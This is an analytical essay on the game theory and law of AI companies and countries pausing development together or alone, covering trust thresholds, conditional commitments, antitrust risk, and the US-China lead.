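The word "everyone" weakens the pledge further. If a company thinks each of its four rivals is 80 percent likely to be willing to stop, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four are willing is only 41 percent. If nobody expects one of the companies to stop, none of the others is bound by its promise. A pledge would commit its maker to much more if it named the competitors it depended on and specified what each would have to do, and by when.

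### Making the stops simultaneous

The simplest solution is to set a date, such as 1 March. Both firms can check the date independently, so neither has to wait for the other to stop first. The date isn't binding, but above the joint-stop threshold it doesn't need to be, because each firm will want to stop on that date if it expects the other to. Each must be sure that the other has accepted the same date on the same terms. If A suspects that B regards 1 March as a target for negotiations, A should think B less likely to stop that day, and the plan may fail for that reason alone.

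A third party could help, depending on its job. An inspector who only reports promptly whether each firm has stopped may make the date harder to keep, because a firm loses less by waiting to verify that its rival has stopped. Suppose instead that each firm gives the inspector the means to halt its training, and the inspector halts both firms or neither. A never-stopper would refuse to take part, so the willing firm would keep racing and get R instead of the U it would have got by keeping a fixed date. This removes the loss in the numerator of the threshold, and a firm has nothing to lose by accepting, however little it trusts its rival.

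That conclusion follows from the model's payoffs, but it assumes that the inspector controls everything that matters. A firm might surrender one data centre and train in another, or keep improving its algorithms. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor and prevent than access to computing power. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement can produce more capable AI. A joint stop that covers only the largest training runs may therefore become less effective over time.

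Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts all further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting between countries would be hard to arrange unless the participants shared algorithms and other secrets. Red-lighting is simpler for inspectors, who only have to keep everything switched off, but firms may be reluctant to accept a halt with no agreed way to end it.

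The third repair is a binding conditional commitment. Moshe Tennenholtz gave one formal account of it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of a game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. In the stopping game, a firm might submit a program that stops if the other program's text is identical to its own and continues otherwise.

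If both firms submit this program, the texts match, both firms stop, and each gets 10. If B submits anything else, A's program continues, and B can get at most 1.18. Neither firm gains by changing its program alone, so joint stopping is an equilibrium.

The same program also works in the prisoner's dilemma, where a fixed date would fail because each firm would carry on after the other stopped. A firm would get 20 by continuing while its rival stopped. But if it submits a program that continues, the two programs don't match, so its rival's program continues too and the firm gets 3.33 instead of the 10 it would have got with the matching program. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain outcomes that give every player at least what it could guarantee for itself. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, reaches a similar result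 for two players who can each make a commitment that depends on the other's, or make none.

These commitments avoid the circle because they depend on the other firm's commitment, which is settled before anyone acts, whereas the pledge to pause after others pause depends on what the other firm has done. The willing firm also no longer needs to trust its rival's intentions. A never-stopper would submit a program that continues, and the willing firm's program would read it and continue too, so the willing firm would get R rather than U.

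No company can read another's managers in this way. The nearest equivalent is a contract that takes effect only when every party has signed, with a penalty large enough to make breaking it unprofitable. American states used the same sort of trigger in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member has passed a law giving its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but the laws take effect only once the members together hold a majority of all electors.

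In practice, too, the companies' texts would have to match. If A's draft bans small experiments and B's allows them, the companies haven't signed the same contract, and both may go on racing even though each was willing to stop. They would also need a court to enforce the contract, and a US court might find it illegal.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a firm that decides by itself to produce less or improve its products more slowly. Even if several firms behave alike, a court needs evidence that they agreed to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic described this as a decision about its own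 standards, which Section 1 would allow. An agreement with OpenAI that both would delay until January would put Anthropic at legal risk.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for AI services sued those companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They say the companies agreed to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions worth less. According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and the heads of the other three businesses publicly responded in agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

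The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that this is dangerous as well as illegal, because it leaves AI safety to private agreements between profit-making companies.

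Whether the companies agreed to anything is debatable. The complaint draws on their public statements, and executives who praise the same essay on the same day may simply share an opinion. If a court did find an agreement, the companies couldn't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding in effect that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a joint stop by saying the race was dangerous would be making much the same claim. It might do better to argue that a common safety standard gave customers a better product, though that argument would fit a modest standard more easily than a complete stop.

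The features that make a joint stop work thus also create the most risk under competition law. A named date, a list of parties, a shared definition and a penalty for breaking the deal would help firms coordinate, but they would also be strong evidence of an agreement. A vague promise to slow down if others do does little to end the race. It carries less legal risk, though the lawsuit suggests that it still carries some.

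Amodei anticipated the problem, writing in the essay that the government need not take part in talks between the companies but should mediate "or at least enable" them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought coordination on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one. Both remarks are now in the complaint.

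A waiver would have to do more than promise that federal agencies wouldn't prosecute, because customers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption. It could also require every company subject to American law to stop on the same date, and penalize those that didn't, so that competitors wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

### Scott Alexander's two pauses

Alexander (2026), who coined the name SURA for stopping alone, favours stopping together. *Against SURA* sorts plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. One of these, Plan A, is a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last for decades. People would use the time to research alignment or ways of increasing human intelligence, or to strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

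Plan C is for a world that has failed to get a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", would pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest other company, which might be six months or only two. They would use the pause for alignment research, then release a system they hoped was safe just before the others overtook them. Alexander wants them to save their lead until AI is on the brink of superintelligence, so that they can do the research with AI at that level. He calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

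Both of his preferred pauses are joint. In his earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes a pause that would include China, and an opponent keeps objecting as if China would not take part. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret.

The leaders' pause differs somewhat from the model's joint stop. The race would resume when the trailing company caught up, so the leaders wouldn't receive J. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, danger comes from advancing the frontier. If that also holds when some firms are behind, a trailing company adds no new danger while it covers ground that the leaders have already crossed safely, and a six-month lead would give about six safe months. The pause is worthwhile mainly if the research the leaders do in those months succeeds, and the model doesn't include that research.

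A joint pause would also be hard to maintain. The partners would have to agree on how close the trailing company was, and each would know that the other was preparing to release a system. A partner that feared being second might restart early. In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the more careful companies may fail even to arrange a pause among themselves.

He objects that stopping alone gives up these chances in advance. A careful company that stops today loses the lead it would later have used for research. If its safety staff resign, as he says SURA would require of them, it also loses the people who would have done that research. If the campaign for a global pause then failed, the companies still in the race would be those that worry least about safety. Nicholas Decker agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues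 that companies need a lead and some market power to take costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused now, those behind would catch up and companies would take greater risks.

Alexander defends his position with analogies. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He says the better side needn't give up just because it tried its hardest to strike a bargain and failed.

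Ben Pace goes through these analogies in his post but thinks they leave out what the better side is doing. In one of his own, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should then reward the second group. In another analogy, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. Unlike Ukraine's army, which doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine, a careful AI company might build the system that ends in disaster.

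Much of this disagreement depends on whether a careful company adds to the danger by staying in the race. If it is level with a rival that will go on regardless, and the danger depends only on the most advanced AI, its departure doesn't make anyone safer, which favours Alexander. But his plan needs the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, and those companies would be the ones advancing the frontier. If they stopped, the danger would ease until somebody caught up. Alexander can still reply that the time would be more useful later, when better AI could help with the research, but this relies on a guess about how the research will go.

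Vitalik Buterin objects mainly to the principle. He favours acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way, a test he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. A company that races because it considers itself the good side fails this test, since its competitors may think the same about themselves. Alexander answers that he, too, wants everyone to bargain first. The two mainly disagree about what to do if bargaining fails.

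Mowshowitz agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and the world should prepare for that. He doubts that calls to stop do as much damage as Alexander fears. Public alarm and departures from AI companies may help both a later pause among the leaders and a global one, and different people can work on different plans. Irving's version of a pause, which ends if nobody follows, avoids much of the damage because a company that can resume hasn't lost its whole lead.

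The AI Futures Project, whose labels Alexander adapted, puts the steps in a different order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains the group's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a pause lasting only as long as the lead would not be enough. The group favors pausing research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would support resuming only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

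## The case for not stopping while rivals continue

Many people who take the danger seriously still think a firm should keep going as long as its rivals do. Some believe that leading is worth the risk, so no rival would follow a firm that stopped. Others say the disaster would hit a firm whether it raced or not, or that a careful firm that stopped would only leave the work to careless ones. These arguments rest on different assumptions and fail in different circumstances.

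### When leading is worth the risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps working after its rival has stopped if α, the gain from further work, exceeds the hazard λ, no matter how fast news travels or how much the firms trust each other.

On fairly ordinary estimates of the risk, most AI firms would continue after a rival stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence, based on surveys of AI researchers. Spread evenly over three years, that is a hazard of about 0.054 a year. At that hazard, a firm would continue alone if it expected another year's work to raise its profits permanently by more than about 5.5 percent, and most AI companies expect to grow faster than that.

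Fudenberg and Koh also prove that when firms can see each other perfectly, they push the frontier, in every equilibrium, at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started. Rivalry isn't really the problem up to that point, since a monopolist would go that far too.

But α may not stay high. In one of their examples, better AI lowers a firm's production costs, and each further improvement saves less because the remaining costs are smaller. In their illustrative figures, costs fall by 63 percent a year and the gain from further work starts at a rate of 1. Two evenly matched firms that could observe each other perfectly would then stop within about 2.7 years, even at a hazard of 0.054. AI that keeps opening up new markets might keep α high for much longer.

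The comparison between λ and α also includes only lost profits. If a firm's leaders think a disaster would be m times as bad as losing those profits, they should stop once mλ is greater than α. With λ at 0.054 and α at 0.5, m must exceed about 9. A leader who counts the loss of their own life may well put m above that, so the argument for not stopping is better as a prediction of what companies will do than as advice to the people who run them.

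### A disaster that strikes either way

A firm might accept that the disaster would be far worse than losing the race and still see no reason to hold back, because holding back wouldn't protect it. The finance researcher David Tan gives this argument a mathematical form. In the model that Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader takes a share 1 − S of its value and the follower a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

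Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. At the point of indifference the two payoffs are equal, and because the disaster term is the same in both, it cancels:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. D has dropped out, so a worse disaster doesn't make anyone wait longer. D still affects whether deployment is worth anything to the leader at all. The leader's payoff is positive only above a second value, the survival threshold:

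V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

In the "suicide region" between the two thresholds, players expect to lose by deploying, but they deploy anyway because they expect to lose more by waiting.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If the prize is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each tries to deploy first. If each player would instead lose 1,000 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 10.

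The result depends on the assumption that a player that waits receives the follower's payoff, which means the other player has already deployed. The comparison therefore leaves out the case in which neither deploys. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is under way, so the opponent's acceleration is the default and cannot be deterred.

That case can be put back. Suppose that when one player holds back, the other does so too with probability q, and that if neither deploys, both get zero. With S = 0, waiting now costs (1 − q)(1 − π)D on average, and the point of indifference becomes

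V = (I + q(1 − π)D) / π.

The loss from a disaster, D, now affects the decision again, multiplied by the chance that the other player will also hold back. With a prize of 25 and a disaster loss of 100, a player should hold back if it sees more than a 50 percent chance that the other will do the same. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 5 percent. The size of the disaster therefore does deter racing, as long as there is some chance that the other player will hold back too.

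If q is 1, the new threshold equals the survival threshold and the suicide region disappears. Tan gives the same threshold for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first survives. His contrast between nuclear weapons and AI depends on whether a player that holds back can expect the other to hold back too.

Tan expects very little from voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. He would require the first firm to deploy to put up a large sum, and to forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. He would also guarantee the follower part of the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40 percent of the prize would make the players wait as long as someone who cared equally about both players would want.

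The cancellation also fails when one player is well ahead. Tan assumes that systems get safer with more research time, but compares leading and following at the same moment. If the rival is a year behind, a leader that waits gives everyone another year of research before anyone can deploy. Suppose that year raises the chance of safety from 80 to 85 percent, including for the rival. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the leader expects to lose 150 by waiting and 190 by deploying now. Tan also says that a leader can put safety first if it can verify that its rival is far behind, although a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

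### Leaving the frontier to careless firms

So far both players have been equally careful. A firm that thinks it is safer than its rivals has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the firm's own system has a probability π₁ of being safe and the rival's has π₂, then in a winner-takes-all race leading beats following by

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂).

Suppose the firm's system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. If a disaster costs 100, the last term is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the firm would be willing to go first even if the prize were worthless. If a disaster costs 1,000, the last term rises to 100, so a firm that is safer than its rival races harder the more it fears disaster. Tan infers that a serious accident could speed up the race if it made each firm more afraid of the others' systems.

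The argument for continuing can be correct. Some company is the most careful, and if a single system is going to decide how things turn out, it would be best for that company to have built it. Dario Amodei relies on something like this argument when he explains why Anthropic exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back, so the odds are not fixed as they are in a roll of dice. He adds that well-made systems are among the best defences against badly made ones.

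Every firm in the race can make the same argument, however, and several do. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified racing by pointing to the shortcomings of someone else who might win. If two firms each believe they are ten percentage points safer than the other, at least one of them is wrong, yet both count that margin as a reason to go first. A particular firm may still be right about itself, but its confidence is poor evidence because its competitors are confident too. A comparison by outsiders with access to both firms would be better evidence.

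Even a firm that really is safer has to ask whether its rivals would follow it. When the disaster is bad enough to swamp everything else, the firm is choosing between its own risk, if it goes ahead, and its rival's risk multiplied by the chance that the rival doesn't hold back. It should therefore hold back if

q > 1 − (own risk / rival's risk).

A firm with a 20 percent risk, facing a rival with a 30 percent risk, should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will do the same. If its risk were a tenth of its rival's, that chance would have to be more than 90 percent. The argument for continuing is therefore strong for a company that is far more careful than its rivals, but quite weak for one that is only somewhat more careful.

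A careful firm may also speed up its rivals. Amodei accepts this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic has done more good than harm through what he calls a race to the top. By this he means adopting responsible practices that competitors then copy, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit says that a particular practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

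That is one executive's account of his own company, and it's hard to know what the other companies would have done anyway. If he is right, though, rivals do respond to what a leading company does, which helps the case for stopping first. But a company gives up much less by copying a safety practice than by copying a stop, so rivals that would do the first might not do the second.

### A model that favours a moratorium

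Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan about two states racing to superintelligence. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W. Loss of control harms each state by C.

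For two evenly matched states, their formulas give the values of C above which a state will pause:

| | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state wants to do what the other does, as in the assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing easier, because a sprint is less certain to succeed.

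The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a state's own restraint changes the probability of disaster, not from the size of the disaster, which can be just as large in Tan's model. For evenly matched states in the first row, the risk is 15 percent if both race. If one pauses, the state that pauses still wins about 18 percent of the time, and does so safely, which lowers the overall risk to about 12 percent. If both pause, the risk is zero. In Tan's basic model, somebody always deploys, and the probability of disaster is the same whoever it is. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions lie between these, because the danger stays the same if one firm stops but ends if a second firm stops too.

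The word "moratorium" is too strong for what the payoffs describe. A state that pauses in this model can still win the race, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. That is closer to pacing than to stopping, and a state sacrifices much less by doing it than by giving up the prize. The model also assumes zero risk after a pause, which is optimistic because it requires a cautious developer to solve every problem.

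In the model, a country with a large lead may prefer to pause even while its rival races. In the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, one such country would win 90 percent of the time if both sides behaved alike. If it pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls to 67 percent, but the risk of disaster also falls, from 15 percent to 5. It prefers this whenever losing control is at least about as bad as winning is good. The laggard won't pause too unless losing control is more than roughly 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

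### More than two rivals

When λ is greater than α and every stop is immediately visible, the backward induction that ends a two-firm race also ends a five-firm race. After each stop, the remaining firms face the same problem with one fewer firm, so the first firm can stop knowing that its decision will lead all the others to stop.

Each step relies on the one after it, so the whole argument depends on the last firm's decision. If one of the five firms will never stop and the others know it, that firm will carry on even when it is the only developer left. The firm before it then gains nothing by stopping, and neither does the firm before that. Since the danger depends only on the frontier, four of the five could stop without reducing it.

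The stopped firms would resume racing if they could. In the running example, with a hazard of 1, suppose each of a firm's four rivals accounts for a quarter of the damage that rivals' progress does to its profits. If one rival never stops and the other three have stopped, the firm gets about 0.86 by stopping and 1.51 by racing.

A firm usually doesn't know whether any of its rivals is a never-stopper. If it has four rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to follow it in stopping, the chance that all four will follow is only 41 percent. The chance that exactly three will follow is also 41 percent. So the firm can expect more than three rivals to follow on average and still think the race will probably go on. For the chance that all four follow to reach 80 percent, each would have to be about 95 percent likely to follow.

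With more rivals, the news also has to reach more firms in time. In the running example, where the average delay is two years, a single rival has a one-in-three chance of hearing in time. If there are four rivals and the news reaches each of them independently, the chance that all four hear in time is one in fifteen.

Adding players doesn't strengthen the case for stopping in the other models either. Tan notes that the harm from a disaster cancels out between every pair of players, however many there are. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more states in the race.

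These figures depend heavily on the assumption that rivals decide independently. If one government can order all its developers to stop, they count as one rival. If the probability of such an order is 0.8 and four firms would all obey it, the probability that all four stop is 0.8, compared with 0.41 if each independently had a 0.8 probability of stopping. A firm worried that one of four competitors will let it down might do better to lobby for a law than to look for more trustworthy competitors.

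### The American lead over China

China is the rival people most often mention when they argue against an American pause. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. If 24 Chinese developers each independently had an 80 percent chance of following an American stop, the chance that all would follow would be about one in 200. No American company could plan on that, so it would have to hope that Beijing would decide for all of them. The argument is therefore mostly about the Chinese government.

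If a trailing developer adds no new danger until it catches up, an American pause could safely last as long as the American lead. The research group Epoch AI found early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

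The points gap between the best American and Chinese models has widened quickly in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Huxiu on 8 December, reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of the change comes from the test, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that models carry out as agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

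Other reports make China and the United States look nearly level. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. But a small percentage can still amount to several months of progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index is 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and 3 percent of that is about 5 points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 5 points would take between four and five months.

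Converting points into months is imprecise, though. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones in early 2026. The open models were 8 points behind, which would be nearly seven months at the average pace, but the measured lag was four months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimate depends on whether one compares the Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the American models, and prefers the line.

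Past lags suggest that if American companies paused, China would need somewhere between four months and a little over a year to reach today's American frontier. It could take longer now because 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It could also be quicker if American models stayed on sale during the pause, because Chinese developers could keep learning from them. Public rankings also leave out models that companies in either country haven't released.

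A seven-month lead isn't long to make AI safe. In Tan's model, the remaining risk shrinks at a constant rate as research continues, so we can estimate how much those months might reduce it. Suppose five years of research have brought the risk down to 20 percent. Another seven months would bring it to about 17 percent, two more years to about 10, and ten more years to under 1. Real research won't follow such a neat curve, but the example shows why two people who agree about the length of the lead can want very different things.

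In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could get this time without giving up the American lead. The lead probably wouldn't cover even one year, which may be why he wants to gain the time by slowing the race rather than pausing. In November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

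On 6 December he gave more detail, saying that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought the chance of China joining was "very low", but that it was worth trying. He considered a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would adopt controls at home and hold China back through security measures and export restrictions, while China would limit its own development because advanced AI threatened the Communist Party's power. This wouldn't require the two governments to trust each other, or even reach an agreement.

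Some slowing is possible without losing the existing lead. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That is shorter than the average lead of seven months, but the upper estimate is longer than the smallest lead since 2023. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run delays such AI by only two or three days.

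The AI Futures Project starts from the same short lead and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It expects making AI safe to take many years, so it needs China to slow down too, and it treats an early American pause as an opening offer. Amodei thinks the safety problem is probably closer to being solved, so he can settle for the time available without China's cooperation.

They also seem to differ over how bad it would be to fall behind. For Amodei, a Chinese lead is a disaster in itself, which in Fudenberg and Koh's terms makes U, the value of stopping alone, very low. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models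 would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, he doubts that the country that built it would still control it.

If Amodei's "very low" means about a 5 percent chance of ending the race, a permanent American stop would be a bad bet even on the running example's favourable figures, under which it would need a 17 percent chance. The AI Futures Project, however, proposes a pause that could end. If the Americans paused for three months and nobody joined them, they might lose three months of a seven-month lead. A 5 percent chance of ending the race might justify that much smaller loss. The danger is that the Chinese government, knowing the Americans could restart at any time, would use the three months to catch up.

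## How fast a stop is seen and how far the rival is trusted

A firm that wants the race to end can stop first or agree with its rival to stop together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the better choice depends on how soon the rival learns of a stop and how likely it is to follow. When firms learn of a stop sooner, stopping first is easier because the rival responds sooner. But an agreed stopping date is harder to keep, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

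The first-stop and joint-stop thresholds have the same numerator, R − U, so detection speed affects only the denominators. In the running example, a firm must see at least these chances that its rival is willing to stop:

| Average delay | Chance needed to stop first | Chance needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 30% | 7% |
| 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| 1 year | 11% | 12% |
| 6 months | 8% | 18% |
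| 3 months | 6% | 29% |
| 1 month | 5% | 52% |
| 1 week | 5% | 82% |

The two thresholds cross at a delay of about 13 months (ω ≈ 0.91), where either way of stopping needs a chance of about 12 percent. Stopping first needs less trust than stopping together if news arrives faster than that, and more if it arrives slower. The chance needed to stop first never falls below about 5 percent, because the rival may never stop, however fast the news arrives. As news gets faster, the chance needed to stop together keeps rising towards certainty, because a firm that loses almost nothing by waiting for proof will act without it only if it is almost sure of its rival.

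### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh's main result divides trust into three zones. With a two-year delay, the boundaries between them are 9 and 17 percent, as shown in the table, or odds of about 0.096 and 0.21.

When trust is below 9 percent, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. A firm that has heard nothing may be facing a never-stopper, a willing firm that is still racing, or a willing firm that has already stopped but whose news is still on its way. If the rival is a never-stopper, stopping now loses R − U compared with waiting for news. If the rival is willing, stopping now gains at most the larger of J − W, the gain from keeping a common date, and F − R, the gain from leading a rival that will follow. When trust is below both thresholds, neither gain makes up for the risk of a never-stopper, so waiting is always better. Since both firms wait, no news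 ever comes. Choosing a stopping date at random doesn't help either.

Between 9 and 17 percent, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which they never stop. Neither firm will stop first, so two firms that are already racing need a way to settle on a date to stop.

Above 17 percent, two willing firms can no longer be certain to race for ever. The chance that they do is at most

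(first-stop threshold ÷ trust)².

For instance, if trust is twice the threshold, the limit is 25 percent. The limit is a square because the race lasts forever only if both firms hold out.

This limit covers only the chance that willing firms never stop. They may also stop too late, after waiting for each other while the hazard continues. With a two-year delay, the firms could avoid that wait by stopping together, which is still an equilibrium in this zone.

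### When faster news makes things worse

Fudenberg and Koh follow one level of trust, 0.09, as news gets faster. At that level, a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing. If news takes more than about 28 months on average (ω below 0.43), two willing firms can stop together. With faster news, each would rather let the date pass and wait for proof, so the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worth the risk only when the average delay falls below about seven months (ω above 1.79). Between these two thresholds, the rival's answer would take too long, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

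Whether a pair of firms faces this gap depends on how much they trust each other. The formulas imply that there is no gap if each firm sees more than about a 12 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, because as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes viable before stopping together fails. Between about 7 and 12 percent, each approach can work at some detection speeds, but neither works at the speeds in between. Between 5 and 7 percent, only stopping first can work, and only if detection is fast. Below 5 percent, no improvement in detection helps, and the firms would have to change something else.

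When the average delay is under 13 months, the first-stop threshold is the lower of the two and the middle zone disappears. All firms race below that threshold, and the squared limit applies above it. Firms whose trust lies between the two thresholds have reason to end the race but can't stop together. Instead, one can stop at once while the other continues until it learns of the stop.

How much the firms lose when one stops first, rather than both stopping together, depends on how long the news takes to reach the second firm. If it takes seven months, there is a 37 percent chance of disaster before the second firm hears, and stopping first is worth about 6 years of current profit, compared with 10 for a joint stop. If it takes a month, the chance of disaster is 8 percent and stopping first is worth about 9 years of profit. So although very fast news makes a joint stop harder to keep, it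 also makes one much less necessary.

The squared limit is still high for firms only just above the threshold. With trust of 0.09 and a three-month delay, the probability that two willing firms race forever could be up to 56 percent. Even instant news would lower that limit only to 30 percent. The firms can do better if both understand which of them will lead, but faster reporting alone doesn't settle who leads.

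If firms are certain that there are no never-stoppers, fast news does much more. Fudenberg and Koh define the overshoot as how far the race goes past the point where it would end if every stop were instantly visible. Once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most on the order of 1/ω in every equilibrium, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay. In the running example, the upper bound approaches about 15 times the average delay as news gets very fast. Better detection can therefore resolve hesitation between firms that already trust each other, but it can't create that trust.

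### A milder race

These percentages all assume a hazard of 1, and many people would put it far lower. The following figures illustrate a milder race and are not Fudenberg and Koh's. Suppose λ is 0.15, which means about a 14 percent chance of disaster in a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits by about 13 percent a year (α = 0.12), and its rival's progress lowers them by about 6 percent (β = 0.06). The discount rate is still 0.1, and news takes three months to arrive on average (ω = 4). Because λ is still greater than α, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

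Stopping first now requires a 32 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop, and stopping together requires a 97 percent chance. In the running example, with the same three-month delay, stopping first required 6 percent and stopping together 29 percent.

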